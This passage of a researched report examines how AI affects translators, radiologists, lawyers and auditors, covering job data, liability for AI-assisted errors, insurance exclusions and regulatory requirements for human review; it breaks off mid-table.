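Such regions might have differed in other ways, such as having more tourists or fewer immigrants. In the underlying paper, which covers 695 local labour markets, Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, and the results held up. Employers also asked less often for every foreign language the researchers examined, including Spanish, Chinese and German.

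Frey estimates that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023. Most of this effect was missing job growth, which is easy to overlook because nobody is dismissed. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that mass job losses among translators had not yet happened.

Wxrks, a translation software vendor, objects that the study measures interest in Google Translate through internet searches. Ordinary people search for it to read a web page, while the large companies that buy most translation use long-term contracts with agencies. The criticism is fair, because an agency in Ohio may work mainly for clients in New York, and local searches would then be a poor guide to demand for its services. But a poor measure would usually make a real effect look smaller, and Wxrks would need to explain why regions with more searches also had weaker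 translator employment.

The evidence that AI has begun to displace translators is that employment, pay and online projects all fell as the technology improved. These figures do not prove the cause. The official job category includes interpreters, whose spoken work is different, and some employees may have become freelancers. But agencies have openly replaced translation with post-editing and cut what they pay for it, so AI is the most likely explanation for at least part of the decline.

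Cheaper translation could create more work for translators, because companies can afford to translate texts they used to leave alone. But they can publish much of that extra text without a translator, whereas hospitals generally need a radiologist to report any extra scans.

### Why Britain is still short of radiologists

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. It had put the shortfall at 29% in 2024, although its method has changed over time. The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them, so its idea of how many the country needs may be generous. Its other figures don't depend on that judgement:

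| | Complex scans | Consultant radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year, 2020 to 2025 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Growth in the latest year | 9% | 4.3% |

The number of scans in England has risen partly because of an ageing population and new screening programmes, but doctors are also ordering more scans per patient. Emergency departments requested twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while attendances per person stayed about the same.

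Patients wait longer as a result. More than a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day target for a report, and the NHS spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to keep up. In the United States, the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The article is an announcement by Aidoc, which develops software to shorten that time. The delays grew while companies were bringing hundreds of radiology AI products to market.

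Hospitals could use the time AI saves to report scans that they now pay for through overtime or outside companies. NHS departments report about 62% of their CT scans with their own staff in normal hours. If AI drafts cut the time per CT report by nearly a quarter, as Northwestern's preliminary results suggest, a rough calculation puts the share that the same staff could report in those hours at about 81%. Hospitals would still have to pay for overtime or outside reporting for the other 19%, and at recent growth rates, new scans would use up some of the gain each year. People who report scans for outside companies would probably lose work first, though many of them also hold NHS jobs.

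So far, most departments have not reported productivity gains from AI. Of those that introduced it in 2025, 28% said it had raised their productivity, 61% saw no effect and 11% said it had lowered it. By comparison, 70% of those that brought in more administrative support or shared tasks among more types of staff said it had raised productivity. The college points out that some AI tools were new and may not have had time to improve productivity.

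The argument that demand protects radiologists' jobs is therefore partly a forecast. Hospitals are short of radiologists and could use much more capacity, but AI has not yet added enough to test what they would do with it. Hiring also depends on budgets. The share of departments with a recruitment freeze doubled to 38% in 2025, so a hospital can be short of radiologists and still not hire any. If AI made each radiologist much more productive, a hospital short of money might extend its freeze instead of clearing its backlog.

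For now, US hospitals seem to be buying AI because they can't get enough people to read scans, according to a vendor's report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The report also finds that hospitals widely adopt the AI tools they can get reimbursed for, which may explain why the most useful tools aren't always the most widely used.

AI can noticeably reduce workloads when it takes over a laborious step, as in radiotherapy planning, where software outlines the tumour and nearby organs and an oncologist checks the outlines. Among British cancer centres that use AI for this, 76% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it reduced their workload, compared with 13% of radiology departments that use it to interpret images. The college still counts a shortage of 230 clinical oncologists.

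### Projects without a professional

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects by themselves. It uses real projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of either its own Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

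A client who replaced the freelancer with the best of these models would still get worse work on nearly six projects in ten. Whether that matters depends on the client's ability to judge the work. A television company with no one who reads Czech can't judge Czech subtitles, so it may pay a translator to check every episode, or publish bad subtitles without knowing. A freelance project also comes with a brief and usually ends on delivery, whereas an auditor has to sign an opinion and a radiologist may have to discuss the report with the patient's doctor.

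The index does not measure job losses, but it has risen so fast that older employment data are limited evidence of how current AI affects jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys, for example, ended when AI could complete almost none of these projects unaided.

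## Who is liable when AI-assisted work is wrong?

Professionals normally remain responsible for the work they sign, even if an AI produced the first draft. Someone harmed by a mistake can claim against the professional or the firm, and sometimes against the company that made the software. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules make claims against software makers easier, but they don't cover purely financial losses. Courts have decided very few cases about professionals' use of AI.

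### One missed finding, three kinds of claim

Suppose a man pays a private clinic for a CT scan of his chest. The clinic's detection tool doesn't mark a small growth, the radiologist reports the scan as normal, and a year later the man has advanced lung cancer.

| Claim | Against whom | What he must prove | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The radiologist, or the clinic as employer | The report fell below the standard of care, and this harmed him | A competent radiologist could have missed the growth too, or earlier treatment would not have helped |
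| Breach of contract | The clinic | The clinic broke a promise, and this caused his loss | The clinic promised reasonable care rather than a correct diagnosis |
| Product liability | The software maker | The software was defective, and the defect harmed him | The tool was as safe as people could expect, or the radiologist would have dismissed its alert |

The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional, and regulators' rules on AI may help shape it. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), juries apply the standard in the United States, choosing between experts hired by the two sides, whereas judges apply it in Germany, usually relying on an independent court-appointed expert.

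A negligence claim can fail even if the radiologist was careless. Many courts ask whether the patient would probably have recovered with a correct report. If prompt treatment would have given the patient a 40% chance of recovery, the answer is no, and the patient may get nothing even though the delay took away that chance.

The contract claim adds little here, because it depends on much the same question about care, and a patient of a public health service usually has no contract to sue on. The product claim doesn't require proof that the maker was careless, but one miss doesn't prove a defect, because a tool that finds 90% of growths misses one in ten even when it works as designed.

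People harmed by errors in other professions face different obstacles. A client who loses a lawsuit after their lawyer cites an invented case generally has to show that competent work would have won the lawsuit. Shareholders who relied on wrongly audited accounts usually have no contract with the auditor, and courts in many countries limit their negligence claims.

### Blame for following the AI and for overruling it

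Radiologists can be sued for accepting an AI's wrong result or for rejecting a correct one. An AI's mistake doesn't excuse the radiologist, who had a duty to read the scan. Rejecting a correct alert may look worse, because *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. The patient's lawyer can then show the court that the software found what the doctor missed. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 worried about the legal consequences of overriding the AI.

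An experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, suggests that they have reason to worry. The researchers asked 652 people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 to do so for a missed lung cancer. They randomly divided each set of jurors into five groups, which received different information about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

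| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had given a correct alert, about 17 fewer jurors in every 100 sided with the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, and 14 fewer in the cancer case. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors were not clearly more likely to side with the radiologist.

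Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case, but in the cancer case the changes were small enough to be chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that they sympathize more with a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes errors. But the error rate is a weak excuse, because if half of a tool's alerts are correct, each alert means an even chance of a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

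The participants were members of the public who read a short description of the case and decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A real jury would hear experts argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and jurors would discuss the case before deciding. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in court.

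Fear of contradicting an AI could lead doctors to order unnecessary tests, a concern about "defensive medicine" that Bernstein raises in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). A radiologist who orders a follow-up for every alert avoids the risk of overruling a correct one, but if half the alerts are false, 50 in every 100 flagged patients have a test they didn't need.

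Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may offer some protection from liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group described another missed brain bleed to 282 people, in two versions with the same injury to the patient. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who read it both before and after.

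### Does following AI advice protect a doctor?

Tacconelli and colleagues found that following AI advice helped doctors when the decision was about treatment. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a different one, with or without the AI's support:

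| Dose given | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but its other statistics show what the figure should be.)

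American adults rated a doctor's choice of the same dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. Ratings from German doctors, whose profession advises German courts, moved in the same direction, but the difference was clear only for the non-standard dose. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even a doctor who went against both the AI and standard practice seemed fairly reasonable to most people.

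Following the AI may have helped more in the dose study than in the brain-bleed case because doctors can reasonably disagree about a dose. A bleed looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out, so jurors may find it hard to imagine missing it. The dose study ran in 2023 and 2024, so attitudes to AI may also have changed since.

### Deloitte's partial refund

Contracts are more useful to a business client, which can refuse to pay for poor work. Deloitte's Australian firm charged the Australian government A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for a July 2025 report on how the government enforces welfare rules. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the report's errors. Newsday (2025) reports that it cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

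Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. It also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, according to BusinessNow.mt. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The government got some money back from Deloitte without having to prove negligence in court. But the department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, which would have made it hard to claim for any loss beyond the fee. If the errors had led to a bad policy, the welfare recipients affected would have had no contract with Deloitte. A professional standards scheme also limits the firm's liability, according to its letterhead.

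A refund also depends on somebody finding the errors. The department had accepted and published the report before an outsider exposed them. Fortune (2025) described a similar Deloitte case in Canada a month later, in which nobody had announced a refund.

### Software licences and the lack of precedents

A firm that has to compensate a client may find it hard to recover the money from the software company. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that legal AI vendors' contracts pass liability to the law firms that use their tools, on the reasoning that the firm reviews the output before anyone else relies on it. Software contracts also commonly disclaim accuracy and cap damages. If a firm pays £20,000 a year for a tool and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most £20,000 of a £1 million claim.

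A licence can even protect the developer from people who never agreed to it. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Supreme Court of Alabama, 2023), a widow sued two doctors and several companies after her husband's death, in a case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The trial court had ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld part of that ruling and sent the rest of the case back.

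No published malpractice judgment in radiology, law, auditing or translation appears to have depended on whether the professional should have trusted or checked an AI. Experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that there were few established precedents in fields like radiology. Claims take years to reach judgment, and many settle privately. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, but those sanctions punish misconduct in court and don't establish what a lawyer owes a client who has lost money.

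### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. The patient in the lung-scan example would have several advantages over someone suing under ordinary rules of proof.

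He could first ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, such as tests showing how often the tool misses growths of that size. He would need only enough facts to make his claim plausible. The court would presume the tool was defective if the maker failed to disclose the evidence, if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it had obviously malfunctioned.

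If the technology's complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that there was one. The claimant then has to show only that a defect was likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The court can presume in the same way that the defect caused the harm. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, or prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

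The maker could not use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, or pay less because the radiologist had also missed the growth. It would remain responsible for defects that its own updates introduced. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use can count as a manufacturer, so a European hospital that built its own report-drafting system might be liable even if it had not been careless.

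The hardest question is how many misses make a tool defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A detection tool seems to be such a product, but no detection tool finds everything. A tool is not defective merely because a better version exists.

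### Who can't use the EU rules

The directive helps patients far more than clients of lawyers, auditors and translators. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A company that loses a lawsuit because of an AI-written brief therefore has no claim under it, and neither does an investor misled by faulty accounts.

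A family harmed by a mistranslated medical instruction might have a claim, but the software's maker could argue that the translation is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The family would reply that the software caused the harm by producing the wrong text. It is unclear under the directive which argument should win.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Tools already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them substantially, so the first judgments under the new rules are probably years away.

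Each EU country also has to put the directive into national law. Germany's new law takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that by 4 December the Austrian government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes a law, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

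Claims against the professional still depend on each country's negligence law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses calls to replace it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over the idea in October.

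The United States has no equivalent national law. State law mostly governs product liability, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. American claimants already have wide access to the other side's documents before trial, which is part of what the directive offers Europeans. But they generally can't rely on a court to presume a defect when an AI is too complex to explain. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, so the Alabama decision may not be a reliable guide to later cases.

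### Will insurance pay?

Professional liability insurance pays legal costs and damages when a client sues. Brokers told Insurance Insider US in May 2026 that most policies did not mention AI. Such a policy may well cover AI mistakes like any others, because it does not exclude them.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage, including Hamilton, which started in 2024. By May 2026, brokers had seen sweeping exclusions in some lawyers' policies, though these were not yet widespread. Insurers were concerned partly because the global law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had submitted a filing with more than 40 AI errors.

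The insurer Berkley introduced an especially broad exclusion in 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies both to a firm's own use of AI and to its failure to spot AI content from somebody else. A solicitor who relied on a client's AI research, as in *Al-Haroun*, could therefore have no cover.

Three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI have attracted more attention. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover accidents and property damage, so they matter less to a law firm than an exclusion in its professional liability policy.

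An insurer can dispute a claim even if the policy has no AI exclusion. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that an insurer might refuse to pay by arguing that a lawyer who passed on unchecked AI output had not provided a "professional service". As of July 2026, no leading case had settled how courts would interpret AI exclusions.

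Insurance Insider US reports that insurers also ask financial companies whether their AI output reaches customers or stays inside the business. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan expect premiums to depend increasingly on how well a firm manages its AI. They also warn that, unlike an ordinary mistake, one flaw in a popular tool could produce claims against many firms at once.

An insurance exclusion can hurt the client as well as the professional. If a lawyer who works alone has no cover and few savings, a client may win a malpractice case and still not receive the damages.

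### Should makers and employers share the liability?

The professional is often the only person who sees both the AI's output and the scan, contract or accounts it describes. Holding that person liable gives them a reason to check one against the other, and some professionals would probably check less if they could blame the AI. It also gives the client one obvious person to sue. Otherwise the client would have to work out whether a mistake began with the software, the documents it retrieved or the way somebody used it.

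But this argument holds only if checking works, and in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists. Liability can't make people notice errors they are bad at noticing, and it may lead them to order unnecessary tests. Doctors may also be unable to check the information behind a recommendation, such as an outdated diagnosis in the patient's record.

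Makers are better placed than hospitals to find and fix a fault that affects many users. Suppose a flaw causes ten serious injuries a year across 200 hospitals, each costing £500,000. Fixing it for £1 million would save £5 million a year, but each hospital sees only one injury every 20 years on average and is unlikely to recognise the pattern. If the hospitals pay all the compensation, the maker has less reason to look for the flaw.

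Employers decide whether staff must use a tool and how much time staff get to check its output. A hospital that doubles a radiologist's caseload because AI writes the first draft helps cause the errors that follow. The hospital may already be liable for its employee's negligence, but a claim about a single reading can leave out the decision to increase the caseload.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it harms a patient. It wants the product's makers held responsible, along with hospitals and others that require staff to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish data on how well their products perform. These laws would benefit the doctors the association represents. Hospitals also generally favor an arrangement that would benefit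 them, with developers and vendors responsible for monitoring the tools.

Radiologists disagree about who is liable for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Sharing liability makes more sense than exempting doctors completely. A radiologist who had the time and information to catch an error should still be liable for missing it, while the developer should be liable for defects and the hospital for unsafe working conditions. An exemption would also be risky for American patients unless claims against developers became easier at the same time, because a patient could lose the claim against the doctor while the software licence protects the developer.

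## What human oversight do regulators require, and can it be shown to work?

Liability rules apply after someone is harmed, whereas regulators try to prevent harm. In all four professions, regulators rely mainly on a qualified person to review the AI's output. Medical regulators also approve the tool, courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible, and audit regulators inspect the firm's procedures. Translation has few rules. Hardly any rules require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

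### FDA clearance for a stated use

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell in the United States software that analyses medical images. The FDA assesses the software for its intended use, meaning the task the company says it is for. Permission to move urgent scans up the queue does not cover marking suspicious spots, and permission to mark spots does not cover scoring how likely they are to be cancer.

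FDA clearance can be narrow. In September 2026, the agency cleared a chest X-ray tool only for detecting suspected abnormalities and showing where they are. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the tool is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. DeepHealth would need further permission to sell it as a report writer.

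AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,430 AI devices, of which 1,376 went through 510(k), the streamlined route for products similar to existing ones. A radiologist still reads the images and signs the report, which goes into the patient's record. The FDA regulates products rather than medical practice, so clearance does not determine how long the radiologist spends on the images or whether the hospital keeps the AI's original output.

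The radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) premarket review, under certain conditions. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that, for one type of software, the agency had put every application it cleared over several years on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market, so the holds are good evidence that experienced developers still benefit from an outside check.

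The petition also argued that radiologists readily notice changes in a tool that affect its safety. The FDA replied that radiologists may not know the true diagnosis until after a mistake has done harm. For example, a radiologist often can't tell whether the tool is right about a suspicious mark on a mammogram until the woman has had a biopsy.

For software that changes often, the FDA recommended a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes what it will change, how it will test each change and what result is good enough. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release those changes without a new application.

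### First Read is not cleared

In June 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to First Read, Aidoc's report-drafting tool. This designation gives a company more frequent contact with the agency and priority in the review, but not permission to sell. Aidoc states that the designation covers four life-threatening findings. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the company intends the tool to cover more than 100. At that time the FDA had not authorised any tool that drafts reports from images, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Hospitals were using such tools in research studies approved by ethics boards.

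Harrison.ai received the same designation for its own drafting tool in November. Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have gained marketing authorisation. That is about 200 of nearly 1,300 devices. Some of the others are recent and may still be authorised.

AI tools that draft reports are harder to test than detection tools, which give an answer about one condition that testers can mark right or wrong. A draft can mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with an earlier scan. The head of Cognita, another company with a breakthrough designation, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible". Harrison.ai's announcement gives internal results for 14 findings. The FDA will have to decide how far good results on a few findings count as evidence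 about the rest.

A tool that never analyses the image may not need clearance. Carey explains in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that, under FDA guidance from January 2026, software can turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation without counting as a medical device. A professional must review and finalise the text, and the software must let that person independently check the basis for the recommendation. But the software only has to make this check possible, and a radiologist at the end of a long shift may not do it.

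### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, diagnostic software must comply with medical device law. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, assesses most of it for the maker's stated purpose. After release, the maker must keep collecting performance data and report serious incidents.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs would record what the system did, but not whether the radiologist looked carefully.

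These duties don't apply yet, because a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

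In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices that use AI, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The devices would stay within the Act, and the Commission could add specific rules for them later. The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations whose members earn money from independent tests, warns that fewer of these tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, says one integrated assessment would cover both the AI Act and medical device law, which weakens the usual objection that keeping both would subject companies to two approvals.

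Most software for lawyers, auditors and translators falls outside the high-risk category. The category includes AI that helps a court research the law, but not the same program when a law firm uses it.

### Why an approved tool can get worse

A tool's performance can drift after a hospital installs it, even if nobody changes the software. A new scanner may produce slightly different images, or doctors may start to scan a different mix of patients. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

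| Per 1,000 scans | 100 patients have the disease | 20 patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 27% |

If doctors start ordering the scan for less seriously ill patients, most of the software's alerts will be false, even though it works as it did before. Radiologists would probably notice this.

A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a hospital needs about 86 patients known to have the disease. If it sees ten a month, collecting them takes almost nine months, and somebody has to identify the patients the tool missed. A tool that changed every month would have changed eight or nine times by then.

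If thirty such hospitals shared their results, they would have enough cases in about nine days, though the average can hide a fault at one of them. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to require continuing participation in an outside registry if it granted the exemption, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. The FDA refused the exemption, citing the limitations of monitoring after release as one reason, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

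An organisation's size may also affect whether it can monitor drafting tools. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, describes an interview with the radiologist Nina Kottler, who reported efficiency gains of 20% on CT and about 31% on X-rays from a study of eight million reports. The interview also covered whether private practices can monitor AI effectively. An organisation with millions of reports can compare errors from month to month, but a practice with five radiologists would struggle to collect enough confirmed cases to do the same.

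### What lawyers must check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the tool, protect clients' confidential information and check the output before relying on it. Partners and managers must set policies and supervise the people who use the tools.

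How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool by hand on a smaller set and found it accurate, reading every contract may be unnecessary. That is reasonable while the tool stays the same, but if the vendor replaces the underlying model, the lawyer is relying on a test of a different program, perhaps without knowing it.

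Some courts require written assurance that citations are accurate. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That statement is the record of the check. It makes a lawyer's claim of ignorance harder to believe, but a lawyer can add it without opening a single case. It may also do little to stop lawyers from citing real cases that don't support their argument, if they take "accurately cited" to mean only that the name and page number are correct.

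Even looking up a case requires some care. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented cases to his ruling, and Westlaw and Lexis both initially added its full text to their databases, with links to the other invented cases it cited. They soon removed the text and now place a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations. Lexis had 889 such decisions by June 2026.

English courts have moved towards checking how firms supervise their lawyers. In *Ayinde*, the High Court decided that guidance alone was not enough and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so. A firm that can show who checked each citation will be able to answer more easily than one that has only a policy.

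### Garfield AI

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, the first law firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the small claims court. Few solicitors would take on a £500 debt at their usual rates, so many clients would otherwise have no lawyer.

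The client must approve each step before the system takes it. The system does not propose case law, so it avoids the best-known type of legal hallucination, invented cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. One of the founders said he would check every output at first and only a sample later.

The client's approval is a useful check on facts, such as who owes the money and when it was due, but a poor check on the law, because clients use Garfield when they have no lawyer to ask. Once the firm moves to sampling, the quality of most letters will depend on how large the sample is and how often the firm repeats it.

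### What auditors must document

Auditing has the most detailed rules about records. Under both international and American standards, the audit file must allow an experienced auditor who did not work on the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. American firms must keep the file for seven years. More senior members of the team review the work, whether or not software helped produce it.

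The FRC's June 2025 guidance explains how this applies to AI in British audits, using a hypothetical tool that scores journal entries. The firm can centrally store general information about a tool, such as how it works and how the firm tested it. The audit team then records in the audit file how it used the tool and what it did with the results. This avoids copying the same technical description into hundreds of files, but each file has to identify the tool's version so that an inspector can find the right test.

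The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, relies mainly on its general standards. A 2024 report by its staff described firms that used generative AI mostly for administration and research. These firms held their employees as responsible for the results as for any other work. Amended standards, which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, clarify how auditors should follow up items picked out by technology-assisted analysis.

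Regulators in continental Europe are adding more specific guidance. Alkan reports that the Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, made AI tools in audits a supervision priority for 2026, after publishing 12 "building blocks" covering governance, data quality and security. The German regulator WPK updated its guidance on AI in June 2026. Germany's standard-setter has also issued PS 861, but that standard covers audits of AI systems, such as those clients use, rather than the auditor's own tools.

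EY tests and certifies its AI before release and then monitors it for drift. This is the right process for a tool that changes often, and a regulator can ask to see the results. But monitoring the tool does not show whether auditors notice its mistakes. When the FRC examined the large British firms, they were not formally measuring how their tools affected audit quality. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that the question is now whether people control the whole process well enough, as well as whether an individual output is reliable.

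### The American health rule on machine translation

The clearest requirement for human review of AI output in these professions concerns translation in American health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions would usually meet more than one of these conditions.

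This requirement still appears to be in force. A presidential order of March 2025 made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older order on language access, but it did not repeal the regulation. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the regulation, but those parts concerned gender identity.

A qualified translator must be proficient in both languages, translate accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics, but does not need a licence or a pass in any particular exam. The regulation does not specify how long the review should take or require a record of what the translator corrected. Enforcement depends partly on complaints, and a patient who can't read the English original is unlikely to discover that the translation left out a dose.

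### A voluntary standard and an open profession

Outside health care, translation agencies can follow ISO 18587, a 2017 international standard for post-editing machine translation. It covers full post-editing, which should produce a text as good as a human translation. The post-editor needs a degree in translation or a related subject, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. The standard for human translation, ISO 17100, requires a second linguist to revise every text. ISO 18587 has no such general requirement, although machine errors that read fluently are a good reason to have one.

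Agencies follow these standards by choice or because a client's contract requires it. In Britain and most of the United States, anyone can work as a translator without a licence. Some places protect a narrower title, such as "certified translator" in Quebec, and many European countries authorise sworn translators for official documents. A radiologist or solicitor who repeatedly approves bad AI output can lose the right to practise, but usually nobody can impose the same penalty on a translator.

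### Approve the tool, blame the person or inspect the firm?

The rules follow three models, and fast-changing software and overworked reviewers cause problems for all of them:

| Model | If the tool changes every month | If the reviewer is short of time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool | Approval covers the tested version and any changes planned in advance | Reviewers may read less carefully than those in the approval tests |
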